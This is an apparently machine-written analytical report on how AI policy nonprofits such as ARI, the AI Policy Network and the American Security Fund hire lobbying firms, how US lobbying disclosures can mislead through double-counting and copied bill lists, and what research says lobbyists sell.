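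An organisation must keep the same method for a whole calendar year, but it can change in January. A sudden rise between December and March may therefore be a change in accounting, and anyone using the figures to track AI lobbying should check the method in both years before treating the rise as real. The method matters especially now because much of the argument over AI concerns state laws, and only two of the methods include the large costs companies will have from fighting those laws in state capitals.

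Even two organisations that use method A may not report comparable figures. Under the guidance, one may ask its staff what share of their time they spent on lobbying and apply that share to its budget. Another may report the whole cost of its Washington office, if it believes in good faith that this is close to the right amount.

### How adding up the filings can count a payment twice

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in expenses for the third quarter of 2024, using method A. It named two in-house lobbyists, Douglass Calidas and Satya Thallam, who had both worked in the Senate, and listed contacts with the House and Senate.

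ARI also had outside lobbyists that year. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Lisa Kountoupes, a former White House liaison to the House, and Patrick Hayes, a former chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin, under a separate contract. In its own report, a client must include what it pays outside firms but leave out their lobbyists, whom the firms name in their own filings. A researcher therefore has to combine the filings to count ARI's lobbyists, but adding up the money in them would count the outside firms' fees twice.

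Suppose ARI paid its outside firms $80,000 that quarter (an invented figure). ARI's $230,000 would already include those fees, and the other $150,000 would have gone to its own staff and other costs. Adding the firms' $80,000 to ARI's $230,000 would give $310,000, which counts the fees twice. The correct total would be $230,000, whatever the firms earned.

Lobbying totals are often published without an explanation of how they were calculated. Legis1 reports that ARI spent $2.81 million between April 2024 and early 2026, and that three outside firms received $600,000, $240,000 and $140,000, a total of $980,000. It does not explain how it calculated the $2.81 million. If that figure is the sum of ARI's own reports, it is the full cost and already includes the payments to the firms. If Legis1 added the firms' income to ARI's expenses, it counted those payments twice, and the full cost was only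 $1.83 million, assuming the figures cover the same period. The published figure could therefore be more than 50 percent too high.

This problem doesn't arise when a client has no lobbyists of its own, because the client files nothing and the outside firm's income is the only record of the payment. For each client, a researcher should use the client's own expenses if it files them, and otherwise add up the income of its firms. A field in the database records shows whether a registrant is its own client. According to the guidance, an organisation's expenses should be greater than the fees its outside firms report. If they are smaller, either somebody has made a mistake or the amounts are small enough for rounding to explain the gap.

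Trade associations create the same overlap. A company with in-house lobbyists must include in its reported expenses the share of its dues that the association spends on lobbying, and the association reports that spending too. A total for "the technology industry" that adds the association to its members therefore counts that share twice, and counting only firms or only clients does not remove the error.

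A lobbying firm can hire another firm to do part of a job. The second firm registers its client as the first firm "on behalf of" the original client and reports the fee it receives. The first firm probably reports the same money too, since it must report its gross income from the client, including reimbursed costs.

### Issue codes and free text

There is no issue code for AI, so filers choose from general codes such as SCI for science and technology, CPI for the computer industry or DEF for defence. Neil Hill added CSP, which covers consumer issues. ARI used SCI, CPI and BUD, the code for the federal budget. A firm can list as many codes as it needs but reports only one sum per quarter, so the filings don't show how much of ARI's $230,000 was spent on lobbying about the budget and how much on lobbying about regulation.

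The issue codes in lobbying filings are a poor measure of AI lobbying because the science and technology code (SCI) also covers laboratories and space research, and a company lobbying on military AI may list only the defense code (DEF). Researchers instead search the free-text field for AI keywords, so their results depend on what filers write there.

The registration and the quarterly report have different rules for this field. On the registration (LD-1), the firm describes issues its lobbyists have already addressed or are likely to address, according to *Page Two*, the Clerk of the House's instructions for that part of the form. Neil Hill's "Regulation of artificial intelligence" is vague, but a new contract may not have a more specific aim.

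The LD-2 covers work the lobbyists have already done, so the standard for detail is higher. If the work concerned a bill, the filer must give its number. The number alone is not enough, because many bills are long and the client may care about a single clause. The Clerk and the Secretary want a reader to understand the issue from the report alone. Their model entry names a defence spending bill, the relevant part of the bill and the subject, "all provisions relating to environmental restoration".

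ARI met that standard only in part. Under BUD, it named AI and a specific group of spending bills for 2025. Under both SCI and CPI, it used the same sentence about the "responsible governance" of AI and other emerging technologies and named no bill or proposal. The entries show that ARI lobbied both chambers of Congress, but almost nothing about what it wanted from them.

### Bills that had already lapsed

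A long list of bills can be less accurate than a vague phrase, even though it looks more informative. Allegiance Strategies, a firm in Virginia, lobbies for the American Security Fund, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety and biosecurity. Allegiance's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter of that year lists nineteen bills and one amendment by number, on subjects ranging from AI and biosecurity to children's use of social media.

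All of these measures came from the previous Congress, which ended on 3 January 2025. A bill lapses if it has not become law by then, and its supporters have to reintroduce it under a new number. For almost the whole quarter, Congress could not have voted on the versions that Allegiance listed. Its lobbyist, Tyler Deaton, may have been asking members to reintroduce some of them, which would count as a lobbying issue, but the report does not mention that. The simpler explanation is that someone copied the list from an earlier filing.

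The later reports support this. For the third quarter of 2025, Allegiance Strategies (2025) kept the whole list and added three proposals from the current Congress at the end: the Chip Security Act, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act and the No Adversarial AI Act. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 still listed the lapsed bills and added the MATCH Act and a proposal on terrorists' use of generative AI. In July 2026, eighteen months after those bills had lapsed, Allegiance Strategies (2026) listed them again in its report on the second quarter.

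The 2025 reports cite Senate amendment 3139 to the annual defence bill from 2024, while the 2026 reports list the same amendment number under the newer defence bill. This may be correct, since amendments in different Congresses can share a number, but it seems more likely that somebody updated the bill and not the amendment number.

Gracey Roskam, a lobbyist based in Alexandria, Virginia, signed a *Lobbying Report* (2026) in January 2026 that repeats Allegiance's early 2025 list word for word, including the introductory phrase. Two lobbyists who work for the same client might share a description or a template. Either way, the two reports are poor evidence that two people independently lobbied on all nineteen bills.

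Even with errors like these, a search for AI keywords would correctly identify the American Security Fund as an AI client in every quarter, but a count of the organisations that lobbied on a particular bill would be wrong. The client could even appear to have an interest in an unrelated subject, because each Congress restarts its bill numbering, and a program that looked up the old S. 1409 among the bills of 2025 would find a different bill. The additions to the list are better evidence of Deaton's current work than the rest of it, because someone had to type them in. They suggest that by the autumn of 2025 his client was paying attention to chip security and to AI made by foreign adversaries.

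Allegiance reported income of $30,000 for the third quarter of 2025 and the same amount for the second quarter of 2026. That fits a retainer of about $10,000 a month, although the reported income is rounded, so the actual retainer could be anywhere from about $8,300 to $11,700.

### What stays private

The contract stays private, including any promises about strategy, exclusivity or results. The filings also don't show how many hours a lobbyist worked. Under a flat fee, Allegiance would have reported the same $30,000 for a quarter whether Deaton spent one day or forty on the American Security Fund.

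Officials can learn more about a lobbying contact than the public can. If a senator's aide asks during a meeting, a lobbyist must immediately tell her whether he is registered and which client he represents. The firm's later report will list "the Senate" as lobbied, but it will not name the aide, the senator or the committee, or give the date. Ten meetings with the sponsor of an AI bill therefore produce the same entry as one call to a junior staffer.

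Filers also do not have to disclose which side they took. "Regulation of artificial intelligence" could describe lobbying for strict rules or against them, and a more detailed entry might not show which. CCIA, which wants federal law to override state AI laws, and EPIC, which has fought every attempt to do so, could both report lobbying on the preemption clause of the FRONTIER Act. Both entries would be complete and correct under the guidance, and a reader would have to check the groups' public statements to learn that they took opposite sides.

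## Which AI policy nonprofits hired lobbying firms, and on what terms

At least five AI policy nonprofits had a lobbying firm under contract at some point in 2024 or 2025: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Network, Encode and the American Security Fund. A sixth, the Center for AI Policy, hired a firm in 2023, ended the contract and then relied on its own staff.

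Registrations don't list fees, so most of the fee totals below are unconfirmed figures from commercial trackers that add up the quarterly reports. The figures for what ARI paid its firms come from Legis1. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, which summarizes that client's filings, lists the law firm Dentons and a total of about $450,000 through March 2026. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* lists $130,000 for Skyline Capitol across four filings.

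In the table, a start date with an exact day is the effective date of the registration, and a dash means the detail is unconfirmed.

| Nonprofit | Firm | Start, and end if known | Firm's income | Issues as worded | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid | 15 March 2024 | $600,000 by early 2026, unconfirmed | "responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" | Lisa Kountoupes, Patrick Hayes, David Peluso, Adam Hechavarria, M J Kenny, Leslie Zelenko |
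| ARI | Mindset Advocacy | — | $240,000 by early 2026, unconfirmed | — | — |
| ARI | Navigators Global | — | $140,000 by early 2026, unconfirmed | — | — |
| ARI | Neil Hill Global Strategies | 19 November 2025 | — | "Regulation of artificial intelligence" | Jonathan Hale, Narda Jones |
| Future of Life Institute | Dentons | 2023 | About $450,000 by March 2026, unconfirmed | "Advocacy related to artificial intelligence policy issues" | Matthew Cutts, Callie Fuselier, Patrick Kirby, Jordan Cooper |
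| Future of Life Institute | BG Advocacy | 18 February 2026 | — | — | — |
| AI Policy Network | Skyline Capitol | 15 April 2025 | $130,000 by December 2025, unconfirmed | "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" | Chris Stewart, Clay White, Liam Anderson |
| Encode | theGROUP DC | 1 September 2025 | — | — | — |
| American Security Fund | Allegiance Strategies | Probably 2023 | $30,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and again in the second quarter of 2026 | "security surrounding advanced research in artificial intelligence" | Tyler Deaton |
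| American Security Fund | Uptown Strategies | 1 August 2025 | — | — | — |
| Center for AI Policy | Probably Ferox Strategies | 2023, ended after two quarterly reports | — | "Issues related to artificial intelligence and technology" | Cristina Antelo, Mark Williams, James Fitzella, Marisa Sanchez |

The start date of Allegiance's contract is an estimate. The Senate's database seems to number clients roughly in order of entry, and the American Security Fund's number under Allegiance is slightly lower than a client number from September 2023.

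Four more pairings of lobbying firm and nonprofit remain unconfirmed: Michael Best with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, HillNorth with Encode, Kyle House Group with the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, and Holland & Knight with the Center for Humane Technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research group, has lobbied in-house, and its registration took effect on 11 September 2023.

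### What the firms charged

Skyline's fee is the easiest to reconstruct. Legis1 puts its income from the AI Policy Network at $85,000 by the end of September 2025, and Congress.wiki has $130,000 by the end of December. The difference is $45,000, or $15,000 a month for the last quarter. At that rate the first five and a half months would have cost $82,500, which is close to the $85,000 that Legis1 reports. So Skyline probably charged a flat $15,000 a month from the start. (It also seems to have skipped the rounding that the form requires, since $45,000 is not a multiple of $10,000.)

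For the other contracts, only averages can be calculated. If the $600,000 covers ARI's contract with Kountoupes through the end of 2025, it averages about $28,000 a month. The Future of Life Institute's total averages roughly $14,000 a month from mid-2023, if all of it went to Dentons. Allegiance's income from the American Security Fund is consistent with a retainer of about $10,000.

All four prices are mid-range. They are well above Lobbyit's advertised minimum, and only the Kountoupes contract reaches the $25,000 at which Lobbyit says the largest firms start. The averages would not show whether a retainer rose or fell over time.

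### Americans for Responsible Innovation: its own lobbyists and four firms

ARI's registration for its in-house lobbyists took effect on 11 March 2024, and its contract with an outside firm, Kountoupes, followed four days later, according to the U.S. Senate database. ARI therefore hired the firm before its own team could have proved too small.

The small in-house team had senior government experience. Douglass Calidas had been chief of staff to Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and counsel to Senator Joe Manchin, then also a Democrat. Satya Thallam had been chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee and a senior counselor at the White House budget office, according to ProPublica.

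Kountoupes added people from both parties. Four of the six lobbyists ProPublica lists on the contract had worked mainly for Democrats: Kountoupes, Hayes, M J Kenny and Leslie Zelenko. Kenny worked on the Senate floor for the Democratic whip, Dick Durbin, and Zelenko worked for Representative Mark Pocan and the health department.

The two lobbyists with Republican backgrounds had experience that was especially useful to a client interested in AI. Adam Hechavarria had been legislative director to Senator Todd Young, who helped convene the 2023 AI forums. David Peluso had been chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee when the contract began.

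ARI could therefore reach both parties through a single firm. It is less clear that ARI chose its later firms for their party ties. Neil Hill fits that explanation, because both of its lobbyists had worked for Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The teams that Mindset and Navigators assigned are unconfirmed. ARI may instead have wanted more lobbyists, or lobbyists who knew particular committees.

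The bills ARI worked on suggest why it wanted broad access. Legis1 lists AI spending, H.R. 1 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. H.R. 1 was the 2025 budget bill from which the Senate struck the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. ARI presumably lobbied on the moratorium, although a bill number alone does not prove it. Republicans held the Senate, so the amendment to strike the moratorium needed at least a few Republican votes, and nearly every Republican voted for the amendment.

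Outside firms probably received about half of ARI's lobbying money. Legis1 gives a total of $2.81 million for ARI, which may count the firms' fees twice. In its article on the AI Policy Network, Legis1 added Skyline's $85,000 to the network's own expenses of $264,000, which should already include that $85,000, for a total of $349,000. If Legis1 did the same for ARI, ARI's full cost was about $1.83 million, and the $980,000 it paid to three firms was 54 percent of that.

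One quarterly report supports the lower total of $1.83 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 for the third quarter of that year. Over the seven quarters from April 2024 to December 2025, the lower total averages $261,000 a quarter, while the higher total of $2.81 million averages about $401,000. This comparison is only suggestive, because ARI's spending could have risen a great deal after 2024.

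ARI was probably still filing lobbying reports in the summer of 2026, because its entry in the Senate database changed on 20 July, the due date for second-quarter reports. The fees it paid each firm that quarter are unconfirmed.

### The AI Policy Network: one firm for one audience

The AI Policy Network also began with both in-house and outside lobbyists. Its own registration and Skyline's both took effect on 15 April 2025. Unlike ARI, it hired an outside team whose members all came from one party.

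Chris Stewart was a Republican congressman from Utah from 2013 to 2023. Clay White, who signed the registration six days after it took effect, had been Stewart's chief of staff and had earlier worked for Jason Chaffetz, another Utah Republican. Liam Anderson had been communications director to Stewart and to Representative Mike Garcia, and had also worked for Representative Mike Gallagher and for Alex Azar, the health secretary in Trump's first term. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress when the network hired them, so a Republican team could talk to the people who set the agenda.

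Skyline Capitol chose a single issue code, INT, for intelligence. This suited Stewart, who had sat on the House Intelligence Committee. It also put a warning about superintelligence under the same heading as spying and foreign threats, where a Republican with no interest in regulating technology companies might take it seriously.

Legis1 describes this as a division of labour in which Skyline concentrated on the intelligence committees while the network's own staff covered eight subjects, including defence, energy, trade and foreign relations. That reading is plausible, but an issue code identifies only the subject of the lobbying, so Skyline could have used INT for a meeting with any member of Congress. The code is better evidence of a Republican national security audience when combined with the three men's careers.

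If the network included Skyline's fees in its own expenses, as the guidance requires, the firm accounted for about a third of the $264,000 that the network spent by September 2025, and the remaining $179,000 went to the network's own staff and other costs.

A year later the network had a much broader team. On 15 July 2026 Jeffrey Starr signed its report for the second quarter, which is in the U.S. Senate database. He named seven lobbyists:

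| Lobbyist | Background |
|---|---|
| Chris Stewart | Former congressman, Republican |
| Clay White | Former chief of staff to Stewart |
| Liam Anderson | Former communications director to Stewart and Garcia |
| Anderson Ferguson | Congressman from 2017 to 2025, Republican |
| Shaun Taylor | Former deputy chief of staff to Representative Pat Fallon, Republican |
| Ethan Saxon | Former chief of staff to Representative Mikie Sherrill and deputy chief of staff to Senator Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats |
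| Carrie Adams | Former communications director to Senator John Fetterman and digital director to Nancy Pelosi, both Democrats |

Starr's list includes all three lobbyists from Skyline, although a client's own report should leave out lobbyists who work for its outside firm. The three had not left Skyline, because they appear on another Skyline report that White signed the same month. Starr may have made a mistake, or the network may have engaged the three men directly as well. Some of the other four could be contractors too, since the form does not separate contractors from employees.

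The report also lists all seven lobbyists under each of its four issue codes (defence, trade, the budget and science). All seven may have worked on every issue, but it seems at least as likely that the filer copied the same list under each code, so the report doesn't reliably show which lobbyist handled which subject.

The network listed eight measures under trade, all on chip exports or the Commerce Department bureau that polices them, including the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. It listed bills under science on testing advanced AI, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. Under the budget, it asked for money for research on AI alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) and AI control (preventing harm from systems that have other goals). It also wanted Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, and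 to establish it in law.

The earlier lobbying registration listed awareness as its subject. In 2025 the network needed to convince members of Congress that superintelligence was a real danger. By mid-2026 it could ask them to support named bills, some of which also appealed to members concerned mainly about China.

### The Center for AI Policy: mostly its own staff

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for laws against catastrophic risks from AI, used a lobbying firm in 2023 but not in 2024 or 2025. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists four outside lobbyists for 2023. The firm was probably Ferox Strategies, because the lobbyists' leader, Cristina Antelo, founded it.

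The team had contacts in both parties. Antelo had been a legal fellow with the Senate Democrats' steering committee, and Mark Williams had been chief of staff to two Republican congressmen. The firm filed reports for the third and fourth quarters and then ended the registration for reasons that are not public.

The Center's own lobbying relied on much less Washington experience. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists one in-house lobbyist, Jakub Kraus, and shows no past government post for him. The Center made up for this with regular half-hour meetings, held about once a quarter with most of the congressional aides who handled AI policy. Its staff explained the risks, told the aides who else was working on the problem, and offered introductions to technical experts, sympathetic companies and voters from the member's state or district.

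Access is a large part of what a lobbying firm with former officials sells, and the Center's staff met regularly with aides without such a firm. Meeting with aides is a modest form of access, though, and does not show that the Center could reach senators or that the aides changed their advice.

The Center's early lobbying covered the AI Labeling Act of 2023, which concerned disclosure, and a bipartisan framework for AI regulation that was still only a proposal, according to ProPublica. Congress had few bills that suited the Center's aims, and a labelling law would do little to prevent catastrophe. The Center had to lobby on what was available and use its meetings to argue for stronger bills.

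By early 2025 the Center was spending about $75,000 a quarter on in-house lobbying, though this figure is unconfirmed. That is a third of what ARI reported for the third quarter of 2024 and less than ARI's average payment to Kountoupes alone.

The Center ran short of money and closed in 2025. Its in-house registration under the name Center for AI Policy, Inc. was also terminated, but the two events may be unrelated, since an organisation can end one registration and open another. The closure does not show whether hiring a firm would have been wiser. A contract of the kind ARI had with Kountoupes would have cost more than the Center's whole lobbying operation, and the Center would still have needed people to write its proposals.

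A nonprofit that loses a donor can cancel its lobbying firm's retainer and keep its own staff. The Center had already cancelled its retainer, so its staff were its whole lobbying operation, and the next cut would have taken away its ability to lobby at all.

### The American Security Fund: a client and a firm with the same people

The American Security Fund's contract with Allegiance Strategies is unusual because two of the fund's officers are also connected to the firm. Tyler Deaton, who lobbies for the fund at Allegiance, is the fund's president. Nathan Parsons-Schwarz, whom Allegiance names as its contact, is the fund's treasurer. A tax return reproduced by Siviq, a site that publishes data on nonprofits, lists both men among the directors.

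The return also shows that the fund paid Allegiance $937,500 in one year for management and administrative consulting. Allegiance's lobbying reports show income of $30,000 a quarter, or $120,000 a year, about an eighth as much. The ratio is rough because the two figures may come from different years.

The LDA permits this, because a firm reports only its income from lobbying. The firm seems to run the fund for a fee, with lobbying as one of its tasks. But the same two people can decide, for both the firm and the fund, how much of the money counts as lobbying, whereas under an ordinary contract the client has its own reasons to check.

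The arrangement also makes the fund a poor example of demand for lobbyists, because Deaton is in effect renewing with himself when the fund renews with Allegiance. ARI is a better example because it has its own leadership, which decided that a fourth firm was worth the price.

The same return shows that the fund paid Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, $369,000 for "strategic consulting". Whether any of that work was lobbying is unconfirmed. If Brownstein advised on strategy without contacting officials, it had no duty to register. Uptown Strategies, a smaller firm, did register to lobby for the fund, effective August 2025.

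### Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the newcomers of 2026

Encode, an advocacy group founded by students, first registered its own lobbyists, effective March 2025, and hired the lobbying firm theGROUP DC six months later. It appears to have still been lobbying in July 2026, when its entry in the Senate database changed.

Encode's in-house registration lists the same California telephone number as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's, with a different contact name, most likely because both groups use the same outside lawyers to handle their filings. The shared number is therefore not good evidence of coordination among AI safety groups.

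The Future of Life Institute had the longest lobbying history in Washington. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists bills from 2020 to 2022, mostly annual spending bills and the United States Innovation and Competition Act. Few in Congress thought about AI risk then, before ChatGPT. In 2023, the institute hired an outside lobbying team and published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems.

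None of the four lobbyists on that team had been a congressional chief of staff, as two of the six on ARI's team at Kountoupes had. According to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*, which covers the 2023 contract, Matthew Cutts listed no covered position, and Patrick Kirby listed a series of internships. Callie Fuselier had been a staff assistant to two Democratic senators, and Jordan Cooper a special assistant to the transportation secretary. Dentons may still have been the better choice for other work, since lawyers who know how agencies operate can also be useful to a client.

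In February 2026 the institute also hired BG Advocacy, a firm with a Los Angeles address. The two contracts may have overlapped, since Congress.wiki's total for the institute runs through the end of March.

New groups also began lobbying. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, which wants to educate the public about advanced AI, registered its own lobbyists effective 27 October 2025 and filed a first report for that year with the U.S. Senate. The Alliance for a Better Future, which has a similar purpose, hired the firm ACG Advocacy from 1 February 2026. Legis1 reports that Port Side Strategies registered for Guardrails Action Inc. in August, apparently of 2026, to work on consumer protection, labour and telecommunications. Those subjects suggest that Port Side was hired to reach a different part of Congress than Skyline was. Legis1 calls Guardrails Action a company, and its nonprofit status is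 unconfirmed.

### From "responsible governance" to "catastrophic risks"

The groups describe similar worries in very different words. The clients seem to have had a large say in the wording, which matters when interpreting the differences.

ARI's in-house registration and Kountoupes' registration contain the same sentence about responsible governance. The AI Policy Network's report of July 2026 repeats Skyline's sentence about superintelligence. The other report that White signed that month, also in the U.S. Senate database, describes the work more neutrally, as "implications and advancements of regulatory policies" on AI. Its client number suggests a contract that began around the end of 2025, probably for a different client. The same three lobbyists worked on both, so the alarming language most likely came from the network.

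The Center for AI Policy's own lobbying registration is one of the few entries that take a side, which the form does not require. It reads "Support legislation that mitigates catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence." It does not connect those risks to China, jobs or consumers, so it would mainly appeal to someone who already found the risks credible. The Center's outside firm registered to lobby only on AI and technology, with no more specific issue listed.

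By contrast, both a company that opposes new AI laws and a group that wants strict ones could endorse "responsible governance". The phrase suits ARI, whose lobbyists must get a hearing from Durbin's former colleagues and from Young's. It also fits ARI's position as Legis1 describes it, between industry and the groups that warn of human extinction. When ARI hired Neil Hill, the wording became plainer, and the firm added the code for consumer issues. Both changes would make sense for an approach to Democrats on the Commerce Committee, who are more comfortable with the word "regulation".

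Encode says its purpose is "commonsense, bipartisan" AI policy, which describes its political style without identifying the risks it has in mind. The wording is probably aimed at members of Congress who fear being associated with either party's activists.

Allegiance's filings describe its client, the American Security Fund, as a nonprofit for AI safety and biosecurity. *Organization Overviews*, which the fund's sister charity, the American Security Foundation, wrote partly for potential donors, states that the fund exists to confront threats to national security and "protect America's technological leadership". The issue description that Parsons-Schwarz filed with the U.S. Senate in April 2026 combines the two descriptions by referring to "security" around advanced AI research, and a Republican who distrusts talk of AI safety could agree with all of it.

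A group with ambitious aims can describe its lobbying in mild terms. The Future of Life Institute had publicly asked for a halt to training the most advanced AI systems, but its registration refers only to "artificial intelligence policy issues", the blandest description of all. Officials may never read these descriptions, since lobbyists make their case in meetings. Mostly journalists, researchers and rival lobbyists look up the filings, and a cautious group has good reason to tell them as little as the rules allow.

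The wording is weak evidence when it is vague and somewhat better when it is specific, because a firm gains nothing from volunteering a phrase like "uncontrolled superintelligence" unless the client wants to be known for it. The bills a client lobbies on are better evidence than the wording. The AI Policy Network and the American Security Fund began with different language, but by the first half of 2026 both were lobbying on the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. Both had found that national security bills were something they could ask a Republican Congress for, whatever they said about the dangers of AI.

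## What an outside lobbying firm supplies to its client

ARI hired the lobbying firm Kountoupes almost as soon as it had its own lobbyists, so it presumably wanted something its staff could not provide. An outside firm can offer four things.

*Access to particular officials* means that a senator or her chief of staff will take the lobbyist's call. *Knowledge of procedure* includes knowing which committee will handle a bill and how late someone can still change it. *Policy expertise* means understanding the subject itself, such as how developers test AI models. *Credibility with one party* means that its members trust the lobbyist, as Republicans may trust a former Republican aide they have never met.

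The same lobbyist often supplies all four, so the fee alone doesn't show which the client wanted, though other evidence can help.

| Service | Evidence that clients pay for it |
|---|---|
| Access to particular officials | The lobbyist loses revenue when the official leaves, and changes subject when the official does |
| Knowledge of procedure | The lobbyist keeps his clients after his old boss leaves and after Congress changes hands |
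| Policy expertise | Specialists earn more than generalists, especially when demand for their subject rises |
| Credibility with one party | Revenue rises for the party's lobbyists in general when it takes power, including those with no personal tie to its leaders |

### When the lobbyist's old boss leaves office

Between 1998 and 2008, people with federal government experience brought in 56 percent of outside lobbying firms' revenue. Their contacts, their ability or what they learned in government could explain this. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates these explanations by measuring how the revenue of lobbyists who had been congressional staff changed when their old bosses left Congress. It compares that change with the change for lobbyists whose old bosses belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed. A lobbyist's ability doesn't suddenly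 change when a former boss leaves Congress, so it can't explain a sudden loss of revenue.

Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when the senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for the median former staffer. Revenue here means the full value of every contract they worked on, which is much more than a lobbyist's salary. The drop came within six months, with no decline beforehand, and revenue was still down about 20 percent three years later. The true loss may be larger, because some of the worst-hit lobbyists probably left the business.

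The effect depended on the former boss's power. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found losses of 36 percent for ties to the Senate Finance Committee, 31 percent for Senate Appropriations and 35 percent for House Ways and Means, all of which have a say over taxes or spending. Ties to members outside the main budget committees made no measurable difference. The result is therefore hard to apply to AI, because Commerce and Judiciary, which matter a great deal to AI companies, are not among those committees. A tie to one of them may be worth more now than it was in 2008, but this study can't show whether it is.

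The study also does not prove that clients were paying for access. A former aide also knows which arguments persuade the senator and what the voters at home want, and that knowledge loses its value on the same day the access does. The sample was small, with 88 lobbyists who lost a tie to a senator and 145 who lost one to a House member. The study acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of what clients got for their money.

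### Do lobbyists follow subjects or people?

If clients pay mainly for contacts, lobbyists should follow the politicians they know from one subject to the next. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) tested this with records of about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. It treated a lobbyist and a politician as connected if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign, then checked whether the lobbyist changed subjects when the politician moved to a new committee.

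Lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they were connected to into new subjects. If a senator moved from a health committee to a defence one, for instance, lobbyists who had donated to him became more likely to take up defence. The overlap in new subjects was between 17 and 77 percent higher for connected pairs of lobbyists and politicians, depending on which other differences were controlled for. There was no such effect when the lobbyist and the politician came from opposite parties.

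About 17 percent of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a typical politician came from the other party. The share was about 9 points higher among specialists, which suggests that politicians cross party lines to get information. But specialists made up only 7.6 percent of a politician's connected lobbyists.

Clients paid more for contacts than for expertise. Bertrand and colleagues found that a firm earned 8 to 10 percent more from a contract in a reporting period if someone on the team knew a politician who handled the subject, and 3 to 5 percent more if someone specialised in it. Income averaged $63,200 per report, so the connection was worth roughly $5,000 to $6,300. When they followed individual lobbyists across different teams to estimate what each one added, specialists earned no premium. The comparison doesn't hold the client constant, and large companies may both pay more and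 prefer well-connected lobbyists.

The same study found that when spending on a subject boomed, most of the newcomers were non-specialists, and the specialists' earnings didn't rise. This result fits AI lobbying well. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had lobbied on technology policy had "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist".

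But the study's definition of a specialist would work badly for AI. It requires a lobbyist to do at least a quarter of his work, by value, under the same issue code every year. Since AI has no code of its own, someone who lobbied only on AI could spread his reports across science, defence and consumer issues and be counted as a generalist. The definition also measures how narrow a lobbyist's work is, which may have little to do with how much he knows.

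None of this measures procedural knowledge directly, but the fees give a hint of its value. Teams made up of former counsels cost about 7 percent more, even after adjusting for relevant connections, while former aides brought no premium. Congressional counsels draft and pick apart bills, so clients may have been paying for that skill, though counsels also know a lot of people, which could explain some of the premium.

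### Access without the expert

A lobbyist's useful contacts go well beyond a former boss. McCrain, in *Cashing In On Connections*, counted how many of a new lobbyist's former office colleagues still worked in Congress. An increase from 70 to 128 predicted $155,000 more revenue in a year. This is weaker evidence than the study of departing senators, because lobbyists with many former colleagues still in Congress may differ in other ways from those with few, even after allowing for job title and experience.

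The best attempt to separate the value of access from that of expertise studies lobbyists who leave their firms for government. *Lobbyists into Government* (Egerod and McCrain, 2023) identified 815 lobbyists from 412 firms who took government jobs between 2001 and 2020. After a lobbyist left, the firm's revenue rose by 36 percent, or about $320,000 a year, compared with similar firms. The firm had lost the lobbyist's expertise and kept only the relationship, so its revenue should have fallen if clients mainly wanted expertise. The increase was about 40 percent when the lobbyist went to Congress and about 20 percent for moves to an executive agency.

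Egerod and McCrain don't show that the former colleague did the firm any favours. Clients may have paid for a better understanding of what officials were thinking, or because the firm seemed close to them. A firm whose people get government jobs may also have already been in favour with those in power, although Egerod and McCrain tried to rule this out by matching such firms with comparable ones.

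Some of the access may begin before an aide becomes a lobbyist. *Exit Strategy*, a study of congressional staff, found that members who employed future lobbyists gave lobbying firms more access while those aides still worked for them. This is an association, but the study measured access directly, while most of this research has to infer it from revenue.

### Credibility with the party in power

Lobbyists' earnings also depend on whether their party holds power. In the data that Bertrand and colleagues used, Republican lobbyists earned up to 30 percent more than Democratic ones in the first year of George W. Bush's second term, and their advantage shrank when Democrats gained power. Furnas and Heaney (2019) write that firms tied closely to the losing party may struggle to attract clients or charge high fees, while those tied to the winners may need to expand.

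Party credibility is hard to distinguish from personal access, because a new president brings both. Ballard Partners, which has close ties to the Trump administration, took in more than $88 million in 2025, up more than 350 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). Checkmate Government Relations, run by a friend of Donald Trump Jr., earned about $21.4 million in its first year with a Washington office. Many established firms could have supplied someone Republicans would trust, so the size of these gains suggests that clients were paying for ties to particular people, or at least for the hope of them.

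Comparing revenue by party over a short period can mislead. Lester (2024) reported in *Republican lobbying firms outpace Democratic firms* that the top five Republican-leaning firms earned $29 million in the first half of 2024, while their Democratic-leaning counterparts earned $19 million. Democrats held the White House and the Senate at the time, so control of government can't fully explain the difference.

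Encode hired theGROUP DC in September 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. Lester lists theGROUP as the highest-earning Democratic-leaning firm, meaning that at least 60 percent of its lobbyists had worked for the party's candidates, though the firm calls itself bipartisan. Encode may have chosen the firm because it needed Democratic votes or wanted a particular lobbyist.

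### The firms that AI clients hire

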